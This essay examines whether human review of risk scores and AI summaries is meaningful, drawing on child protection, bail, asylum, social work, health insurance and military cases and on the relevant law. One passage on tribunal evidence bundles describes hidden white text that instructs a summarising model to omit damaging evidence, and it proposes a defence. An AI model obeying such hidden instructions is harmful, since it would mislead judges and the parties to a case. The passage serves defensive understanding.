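The teams achieved this by choosing better among children at the same level of risk. They were not following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see it. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer of these hospital visits than the children whom teams without a score had decided not to investigate.

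Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed. Notes from the meetings support this a little. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the increase was similar for words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

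The statistical evidence is modest. If the score had no effect, a drop in injury admissions this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. They also conclude that teams with the score would outperform the software alone, but the trial had no software-only group. Under assumptions that favour the software, its estimated results were statistically indistinguishable from the teams'.

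Every team had the file, so the trial can't show what effect the file had. It does show that an output can help people use a record they already have. The software and the workers had different information, and the workers knew what the score left out. The radiologists were in the same position when they read a patient's history that the AI wasn't given.

### Why statistical rules usually beat experts

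By 1989, psychologists had spent decades comparing experts with simple formulas. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) summarizes nearly 100 of these comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. A statistical rule almost always did as well as the experts or better.

One study tested what happens when experts see the record and the output together. Clinicians and a statistical rule both used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain dysfunction.

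| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| Statistical rule | 83% |
| Inexperienced clinicians alone | 63% |
| Experienced clinicians alone | 58% |
| Inexperienced clinicians with the rule's result | 68% |
| Experienced clinicians with the rule's result | 75% |

The rule's result helped both groups, but both would have done better to copy it.

Dawes and colleagues offer several reasons. A rule always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer may vary with tiredness or the last case they saw. A rule weights each fact by how well it has predicted outcomes. Experts often never learn how their cases turned out, so they have little chance to discover which facts matter.

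In many of these comparisons, the experts had no information that the rule lacked, so they could only reweigh the same facts, and they did so less consistently. The formula for combining two readings would give such a second opinion little weight. A benefits officer who reads Lind's bank statements and decides that the March payment "looks bad" is also reweighing facts already used in the score.

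### Broken legs

Meehl had described an important exception in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Such events are too rare to appear in its data, but a person can tell without data that he probably won't go.

Child protection also has broken-leg cases, where a fact missing from the score should change the decision. Grimon and Mills give the example of a clear allegation of sexual abuse involving a child whose family has no history with the agency. A score built from past records would be low, yet state law requires an investigation. Lind's letter is a milder case because it explains the one payment the software flagged but doesn't rule out undeclared income.

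Dawes and colleagues warn that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to treat ordinary cases as exceptions, and that most of these exceptions are mistakes.

Overruling the software on hunches can erase the accuracy gained from reading the file. Suppose the software gets 800 of 1,000 claims right, and 40 of the 200 it gets wrong have a document in the file that settles the matter. An officer who overrules the software in only those 40 cases gets 840 right. If the officer also overrules it in another 100 cases on hunches that are no better than chance, about 83 of those outputs were right and 17 were wrong, so the total falls to about 773, which is worse than following the software every time. Sixty such hunches are enough to cancel out the benefit of reading all 40 documents.

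### Judges who overrule risk scores

Bail decisions offer a large-scale test of whether people override scores because of documents or because of hunches. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees both the case and a risk score, and can overrule the recommendation that comes with the score.

Those overrides are hard to evaluate because when a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates these missing outcomes using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release many of the kinds of people whom strict judges detain, so their cases help to show how those people behave after release. The paper then compares each judge with an algorithm that releases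 the same share of defendants.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to react less strongly to striking but uninformative details.

This does not show that nine in ten judges should lose their discretion, because the comparison counts a decision as good if it prevents misconduct before trial, and judges may also care about other things, such as whether a defendant will lose a job or has children at home. The comparison also depends on estimates for people the judges detained, which no method can check directly.

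In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac show how much a judge's other aims can matter. Judges responded to the risk scores but were systematically more lenient towards young defendants than the scores suggested. Young people reoffend more, so they scored as high risk, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending. Leniency towards the young was an error if judged only as prediction, but a judge can read the file correctly and still think that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance.

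### Believing the score for some people and not others

Discretion can also reintroduce prejudice, even if the software treats everyone consistently. Suppose Lind and another claimant both score 87 and both have a letter from a former employer. If an officer believes Lind's letter but suspects the other is forged because of the name on it, reading the files has made the decisions less fair. An officer who saw only the scores would have suspended both.

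Fogliato and colleagues describe a similar result from Albright's (2019) study of Kentucky bail decisions. When a defendant's risk was scored as low or moderate, judges overruled the recommendation more often if the defendant was Black than if the defendant was white. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the scores were introduced.

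In an experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), online participants predicted defendants' risk from a short profile, with or without a score. The score made participants more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the score alone, and they were poor at judging their own performance and the algorithm's. The score also raised their risk predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

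In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), members of the public predicted whether real past defendants would reoffend. Advice from an algorithm changed few of their predictions, and most of those changes were towards predicting that the defendant would not reoffend. Feedback is a common remedy for bad overrides, but telling participants after each case what had happened did not lead them to follow the advice more.

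*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the experiments closest to conditions in a public agency. Participants in the Netherlands decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew, using predictions of the teachers' performance and other evidence. They were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. But in one study of 904 people, participants were more likely to follow an unfavourable prediction when it matched a negative stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

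They then repeated the study with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the pattern. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of recent news about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of a risk algorithm had discriminatory results. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the effect is small or unreliable.

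In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear sign that workers responded to the score differently depending on a child's race. The Colorado trial suggests that a score can reduce prejudice in how workers read a file. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The difference is large, but the whole sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had barely more than 20.

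### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

Staff correct errors when they override a score because of an important fact, from the file or the phone call, that the software lacked or misread. Their overrides mostly add noise when they reweigh information the software already used, and prejudice when they demand stronger evidence from some people than from others.

An agency could check how its own staff use the file by comparing how often their overrides turn out right when they cite a specific document and when they cite a general impression. If overrides justified by a document are right far more often, the agency has reason to restrict those justified by an impression. It should also compare override rates for people from different groups who have the same score and similar documents. If officers override the score after reading similar letters in 80% of one group's files and 40% of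 another's, the agency needs to explain the difference.

Like the bail researchers, the agency would be missing outcomes. If officers overrule a high score and pay the claim, nobody may ever investigate whether the claimant had undeclared income, so the override will look correct by default. To find out whether it was correct, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of the claims officers decided to pay, including some like Lind's, and continue the payments during the investigation.

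## What changes when the output is a summary of a long file?

An officer who reads a good one-page summary of Maria Lind's file may feel that they have read the file, whereas an officer who sees only a score of 87 knows that they haven't, because a score obviously leaves things out. Summaries are also harder to check than scores, because they are meant to save people from reading the file. An officer who checks a summary against every page has to read the whole file, so the summary saves little or no time.

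### Three ways to get a file wrong

Suppose Lind's file has grown to 80 pages, and a language model condenses it into 20 statements, each linked to its source. The model could make three kinds of error.

| Error | Line in the summary | What the file contains | Does the link expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | "Lind has had to repay benefits before." | Nothing about earlier repayments | Yes, because it leads nowhere or to something irrelevant |
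| Distorted statement | "The bakery paid Lind for work she did in March." | A payment in March, with no mention of work | Usually |
| Omission | None | The manager's letter about unused holiday | No, because there is no link to open |

The omission is the hardest to notice, because everything left in the summary can be true. "The bakery paid Lind in March, after the date she gave for leaving" is accurate and links to a real payroll entry, but the summary could still lead the officer to stop her money.

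Checking a link can also fail to reveal a distortion when the correction is on a different page. For example, a man might tell an asylum interviewer on page 12 that police arrested him in 2019, then correct the year to 2020 on page 47. If the summary gives 2019 and links to page 12, that page will support it. An official who compares the summary with an arrest warrant from 2020 may conclude that the man is lying.

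### Twenty links in ten minutes

Reading an 80-page file at two minutes a page takes 160 minutes, while checking 20 linked statements in a summary at 30 seconds each takes 10 minutes. An officer who checks the links can expect to catch the unsupported statements and most of the distorted ones. But even perfect checking won't show what the summary left out, because the links lead only to passages the summary cites. To find omissions, the officer has to read the file and compare it with the summary.

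A successful check may make an omission more dangerous, as with an explanation that cites only the payroll entry. Someone who has confirmed 20 out of 20 statements could easily take that as a sign that the summary is complete.

For the check to take 30 seconds, each link must also open at the right sentence, with enough surrounding text to show its meaning. If the links lead only to the right page and the officer has to read all of it, the check takes 40 minutes. If they open the file at page 1, most officers will probably give up on checking.

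An agency might use the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile to decide whether to read the whole file, which takes an extra 150 minutes. Suppose a decision that overlooks a crucial fact leads to an appeal that takes the agency 20 hours, and reading the file always prevents this. Reading then saves staff time on average only if the chance of such a mistake is above 12.5%. An agency that counted only its own staff's time would skip the reading even if one summary in ten led to a wrong decision. This calculation leaves out the harm to the claimant, which may be far greater than the loss of 20 hours.

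### Looking for what the summary left out

An officer could read some pages at random, but that would give any one claimant little protection. Reading eight of 80 pages takes 16 minutes, and if the crucial fact is on only one page, the officer has a 10% chance of finding it. If the fact appears on four pages, the chance rises to 35%.

Sampling is more useful for measuring how good the summaries are. If an agency read 100 complete files and found that nine of the summaries had left out something important, it could be fairly confident that between 4% and 16% of all its summaries had the same problem. This would take about 267 hours, which a large agency could manage once a year.

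A second program could also search the file for passages that count against each statement. Reading two passages for each of the 20 statements, at 30 seconds apiece, would add 20 minutes. For the statement about the March payment, the search would probably find the manager's letter. Ideally, the program would use a different model from the one that wrote the summary, since a model that has overlooked a passage once may overlook it again.

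This search can't detect a subject that the summary leaves out entirely. Suppose an asylum claimant talks mostly about politics but mentions on page 63 that his family has changed religion. If the summary covers only politics, the program has no statement about religion to test. A fixed list of questions, such as whether the claimant mentions religion, torture or children, would catch some of these omissions.

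Another option is to mark the parts of the file that no statement draws on. If the 20 statements come from 20 different pages, the other 60 pages take two hours to read. But many of those may be duplicates, blank forms and standard letters that a simple rule could set aside. If 45 of them are, the officer has 15 pages left, and checking the links and reading those pages takes 40 minutes instead of 160. The system should mark passages instead of whole pages, because otherwise one cited line would make a whole page look covered.

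The estimates for random pages and contrary passages come from arithmetic, not from trials with officers. Marking gaps has been tested at least once, as part of the PaperTrail interface described earlier. The interface made researchers more cautious but did not lead them to edit the AI's text more. Officers probably need a task along with each marked gap, such as recording whether the passage affects the decision.

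The quickest check may be to ask the person the file is about. Lind would need less than 160 minutes to notice that the summary doesn't mention her manager's letter.

### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The UK's Home Office bases many asylum decisions on an interview whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Alsherif and Deen (2026), the department's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The briefing calls for the department to suspend the tool.

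The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots from 2024. The first had 60 officers with summaries and 15 without, and the second had 45 with and 15 without. Together, the pilots logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

Technical specialists reviewed every summary before an officer saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The published figure doesn't separate unsupported statements, distortions and omissions, although each needs a different remedy. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, similarly objects that nobody outside the department knows whether the model invented things or merely summarised badly.

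Removing the faulty summaries protected the claimants in the pilot, but it also prevented the pilot from testing whether officers would catch a faulty summary. The Home Office could test this by planting known errors, including omissions, in some summaries and counting how many officers correct them before issuing their decisions. It would also need a comparison group working from the transcript alone, because officers sometimes overlook facts even without a summary.

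Officers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The saving is hard to interpret because the Home Office maintains that the tool doesn't replace any stage of the process. Officers may have read the whole transcript faster because they already knew the outline, which fits their description of the summary as a refresher. They may also have skipped parts. The published results don't show which pages they read, and the evaluation relied on what officers themselves reported.

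The summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot tool simple. Some officers said that, without references, the summaries saved them little time. Adding references might therefore have made the work faster as well as easier to check. A companion tool that answers questions about country policy does give references, and requires officers to open the full policy document. It saved 37 minutes a case, though the work is too different for a direct comparison.

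Of the 26 officers who answered the survey on the first pilot, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. About six officers (23%, a figure that Alsherif and Deen also cite) were not fully confident in the summaries.

None of the 11 officers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, because officers can't tell whether a fact they never saw would have changed their decision. The Home Office also had assessors review a sample of the decisions, and found similar quality with and without summaries. But the pilot could have missed a substantial difference, because even if the assessors had reviewed all 429 cases, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points in either direction.

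### Who reads the transcript now?

The Home Office began using the tool in April 2026. The minister responsible told Parliament that officers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Alsherif and Deen object that officers do not have to verify the AI's output against the source. Both statements could be true, because an officer could read the transcript and, days later, write the decision from the summary without comparing the two.

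Norris pointed to quality checks on whether the officer considered all the documents. But *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the report of the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, gives the target for routine checks as 2% of decisions. If 90 decisions in every 1,000 relied on a faulty summary, the sample would include about two of them. The assessor would then have to read the transcript to find out what was missing.

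Whether officers read everything also depends on how much time they have. In the inspectorate's survey of 252 officers in summer 2025, 84% said senior managers prioritised quantity of output over quality, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. If managers respond to a 23-minute saving by raising targets, even officers who want to read the whole transcript will lose the time to do it.

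Only six of those officers had used the summary tool, which was not yet in general use, but 38 had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Inspectors found that some staff had misused Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. If the department withdrew its own tool without easing the workload, some officers might turn to an unofficial one whose error rate the department wouldn't know.

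Officers who conducted the interview themselves may remember something that the summary leaves out. In the survey, 73% said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. But officers typically leave the job after about 11 months, so some of their cases must pass to colleagues who never met the claimant. The summary is most tempting for those colleagues, who are also the least likely to notice what it leaves out.

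Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* adds that writing a summary helps officers order their thoughts, so a machine-written one may save time by removing some of the thinking. This is plausible, and the Home Office could test it by having some officers write a few lines about the asylum claim before they see the machine's summary. In this short record-first workflow, any fact that appeared only in the officer's lines would be a possible omission from the machine's summary.

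Claimants could help too, but Alsherif and Deen report that claimants don't learn that the department is using AI and can't see or correct the summaries. The Home Office says it plans to publish updated results for its tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a report in the Guardian.

### Evidence bundles in the immigration courts

People who lose their asylum claims can appeal to a tribunal, which has a backlog of 104,400 cases, nearly double the number a year earlier. Training materials encourage immigration judges to use AI to outline cases, organise and summarise the parties' bundles of evidence, and create timelines, according to Eastern Eye. The software can also list the issues in dispute and use that list to fill in parts of the decision.

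Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges may use AI to summarise large bodies of text, but they "must always read the underlying documents". A judge who follows this rule can still use AI to organise the reading, and some outputs help with this more than others. A timeline that puts the arrest date from page 12 beside the corrected date from page 47 helps the judge notice the correction. An index is easier to check for completeness than a prose summary, because a judge who counts 41 entries for a bundle of 42 documents knows that one is missing.

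The list of disputed issues carries more risk. If the software leaves the claimant's religion off the list, the judge may read the relevant pages and still not decide that issue. The parties would probably notice the omission at once, so a judge could send them the list before the hearing and ask whether it is complete.

The parties can check an AI summary only if they know about it, and judges don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge, disclosed anyway that he had used AI to summarise documents and had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. Checking that each statement in a summary is accurate doesn't show that the summary is complete, but a party who knows about the summary can at least ask whether the judge considered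 a particular document.

The judiciary's guidance also warns about white text, which a computer can read but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. One side could use it in a witness statement to instruct the model to leave out a damaging passage. A judge who follows a link to that statement will see an ordinary page, so putting the original beside the summary won't expose the hidden instruction. One defence is to have the software work from an image of the page, so that it reads only what a person could see.

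The tribunal is also testing software that creates the record itself. The Justice AI Unit describes pilots in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber that transcribe hearings live and turn them into structured case notes. The unit reports less manual note-taking and faster preparation of decisions. Having heard the evidence, the judge can check the notes against memory on the same day, but this check will be much weaker several weeks later.

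### Patient records

A doctor who takes over a patient may have hundreds of pages of notes and only a few minutes to read them. Clinicians who tried the tool described earlier, which links each sentence of a medical summary to its source, said they would check selectively. This is a sensible way to catch errors in what the summary says, since a doctor can open the links for whatever looks surprising or dangerous. But if the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, there is no sentence or link to prompt the doctor to check.

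The doctor is then in much the same position as the medical students who checked the drug handbook far less often when their prescribing software gave no warning. If a summary usually lists allergies, doctors could likewise assume that a patient has none when it doesn't mention any, and check the record less often. A hospital could show the original allergy and medication lists beside the summary and let the model condense only the rest of the file.

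Links from a summary to a medical record can also mislead, because clinicians often copy text from old notes into new ones. A mistaken diagnosis from 2022 can therefore appear on a dozen later pages. If a summary cites four of them, a doctor who checks all four may count one mistake as four pieces of evidence. The links would be more informative if they showed the date and author of the earliest version and any later entry that contradicts it.

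Doctors can miss planted errors even when the record is short. In the breast-imaging experiment described earlier, wrong risk estimates misled many early-stage residents, even though the whole record in front of them was a brief description. Searching hundreds of pages for a missing fact is much harder, but an experienced doctor may know where to look.

### When the recording disappears

After a social worker's visit, the AI may have to summarise a conversation instead of a file, and a recording is the only full record of that conversation. Magic Notes, made by Beam, transcribes such recordings and drafts the case notes. Newcastle City Council's official transparency record, *Magic Notes*, describes a pilot followed by a 12-month contract. Camden Council uses the same tool in adult social care. A worker checks the output before the council stores it in its case system, and Beam deletes the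 recording after one month.

For that month, the worker can check the note against the recording. Replaying a one-hour meeting would cancel much of the time the note saves. If each of 15 statements in the note came with a 20-second clip, checking them would take five minutes. The clips would not reveal omissions, but the worker was at the meeting and may remember what is missing, especially if they check on the same day.

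Once the recording is gone, the AI's note becomes the case record. Suppose the note reads "declined help with washing", but the man had said that he didn't want a stranger to wash him and would accept help from his niece. Three months later, a different worker reads the note and reduces his care. If he complains, nobody can check what he said. If a model later summarises his file, its link to the note can be accurate even though the note is false.

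Early research on these tools relies on people's accounts of using them. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). Such interviews can show what staff value and worry about, but not how many errors they miss. Many staff reported saving time, but the institute called current evaluation approaches "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. The institute's Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but that poorly reviewed notes could have serious consequences.

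Some of those consequences may fall on the social workers themselves. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that they could face professional or legal repercussions for inaccurate notes. A worker who has to defend a note after the recording is gone no longer has the best evidence of what happened, whether or not it would have helped them.

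Councils have good reasons not to keep every recording. Conversations in people's homes include medical details, family quarrels and remarks about relatives who never agreed to a recording. Some people would speak less freely if they knew the council would keep their words for years. A council could instead send the person the note and delete the recording once the time for a complaint has passed, unless someone disputes the note.

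Keeping only the clips behind each statement would preserve a source for everything in the note, but it would delete everything the note had left out, such as the man's remark about his niece.

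## When does a human review count as a review?

Suppose Maria Lind complains, and the agency replies that an officer reviewed her case. This could mean that the officer had her file one click away, read it, or read it and can say why the manager's letter didn't change the decision. The law can impose each of these as a separate duty: to make the record available, to consult it, and to give reasons. An agency can meet the first duty but fail the second if the officer never opens the file. It can also give reasons without consulting the record, since an officer can copy "wages received after stated end of employment" from the software's explanation in a few seconds.

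### European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

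Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. If any human action were enough, an agency could escape the rule by having an officer click "confirm". The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018). IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp the software's output. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that the review should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has supplied since.

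This is a duty to consult the record, though it comes from guidance and not from the law. Under the draft, reviewers were to consider all available input and output data, according to Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*. "Relevant" data is a better standard in one way, because it covers a letter that Lind sends after the suspension and that the software never received. But it also leaves the officer to judge what is relevant, and an officer who trusts the score may dismiss the letter as irrelevant.

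### A score that decides the case before anyone reviews it

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, considered what happens when one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. A woman called OQ in the judgment had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked for the data behind that information, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

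The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that when a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain its logic to OQ because it made no decision, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

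If Lind's agency bought its scores from a company and suspended nearly everyone who scored above 80, the same reasoning might make the company's calculation legally count as the decision, despite the officer's later click. But the ruling concerned a credit agency and a separate lender, and it sets no percentage at which a decision-maker draws "strongly" on a score. The ruling also depends on the score's effect, and the court didn't examine whether bank staff had read the applications before refusing them.

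The EU may loosen the rules. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a slide deck on the EU's plans, describes a proposal to let organisations rely on the contract exception even if they could have made the decision without automation. The EDPB's *Artificial intelligence* page lists a joint opinion that the EU's data protection bodies issued on the wider package in February 2026.

### The UK's version

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

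The Act also makes failing the test less serious. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the GDPR's three exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. If a UK agency's review is only a token gesture, the agency may therefore have broken the rules on safeguards but not those on which decisions can be automated.

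The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, goes further in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote under the earlier law. It says reviewers should weigh and interpret the software's recommendation, consider all the available input data as well as other factors, and be able to go against the recommendation. An officer who followed this guidance would have to read the manager's letter, because it was one of the software's inputs.

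### The AI Act and awareness of automation bias

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

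An officer can be aware of automation bias and still not open Lind's file. Article 14 contains no general duty to read the case record, and a provider might argue that a warning on the screen is enough to keep officers aware. In the hiring experiment described earlier, such a warning didn't improve people's choices. It is also unclear how an inspector would test for awareness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses Article 14 as its main example of a requirement that is hard to check with traditional compliance tests.

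The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But if EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate, it doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could do some of the most serious harm.

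None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that installed its scoring software this year could therefore wait more than three and a half years. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

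### What American doctors must be able to check

American law addresses the problem through its rules for manufacturers. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, on four conditions. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

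FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US medical device regulator interprets these conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the agency replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes another version, which the agency issued on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers may meet the condition in other ways.

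The FDA recommends telling clinicians, in plain language, what data the software needs, how the developers built it, and how it performed in tests, which can go in the labelling. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and identify any inputs that are missing, corrupted or unexpected. The FDA also advises putting the most important information first, because too much information makes independent review harder. For Lind, the equivalent would be a screen that showed the payroll entry and the letter together and noted that the software had given the letter little weight.

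Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition. The FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's risk of heart problems, but it would if the same software predicted risk over the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth without changing the overall approach. The FDA still hasn't said exactly when a decision is "time-critical".

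Software that analyses medical images fails the first condition, so it remains a device no matter how clearly it shows the image. The AI in the chest X-ray experiment would not qualify for the exemption, even though the radiologists could always see the X-ray.

The fourth condition gives manufacturers a good reason to show their evidence, because doing so can exempt their software from device regulation. But the condition concerns what the software lets clinicians review, and they may not look at the evidence, just as most of the medical students didn't open the drug handbook when their software gave no warning.

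The three duties therefore vary a great deal between these rules:

| Rule | Make the record available | Consult the record | Give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the authorities' guidance | Implied, since reviewers must consult it | Yes, all relevant data | The person can ask about the logic of an automated decision |
| UK law, with the regulator's guidance | Implied, since reviewers must consult it | Yes, all available input data | The organisation must give information about an automated decision |
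| AI Act, Article 14 | Only as far as oversight requires it | No general duty, but two people must verify biometric matches | Not covered in this article |
| FDA guidance | Yes, for software to qualify for the exemption | No | The software must show clinicians the basis for its recommendation |

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with the Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied claims without opening the patients' files. A system called PxDx checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. When it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

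The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna evidently designed the process assuming that nobody would read the files, so telling the doctors to be more careful would have achieved very little.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The second point is fair, but a patient who has already had a test may then have to pay for it. Cigna could also argue that a doctor doesn't need the file to see that two codes don't match. But then the doctor adds nothing to the software's comparison, and a patient who reads that a medical director reviewed the claim will get the wrong impression.

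State legislators have since written more specific duties. Under California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review such denials, exercise independent judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

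California's law requires reviewers to consult the record more clearly than any other rule described here, because it lists what they must consider. It might not have applied to every PxDx denial, since an insurer could argue that a mismatch between codes isn't a judgement about medical necessity. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review. A minimum could be counterproductive, because simple cases don't need it and a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else.

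### Military decisions made in a minute or less

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues present these shootdowns as one of the most tragic examples of automation bias. They say the operators followed the system's threat classification despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong.

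The British inquiry's findings make the Tornado case less clear. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked full information about the surrounding airspace. The inquiry also criticised their training, which hadn't focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

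The crew may have had good reason to doubt the system in general, but they had little evidence about this aircraft. Their error may therefore not be automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. How the army equipped and trained its crews may explain the lost aircraft better than how those crews treated the evidence they had.

In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

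The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. The accounts of what happened conflict, but the rules could have required an independent check even if officers spent 20 seconds on each name. Records of what the analysts opened, and for how long, would help show how carefully they checked.

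### Bias or misuse?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts in Gaza had no reasonable chance to verify a target, or to act on what they found, automation bias can't explain the resulting deaths. They call such cases wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. Their argument follows from their strict view of what counts as access to evidence.

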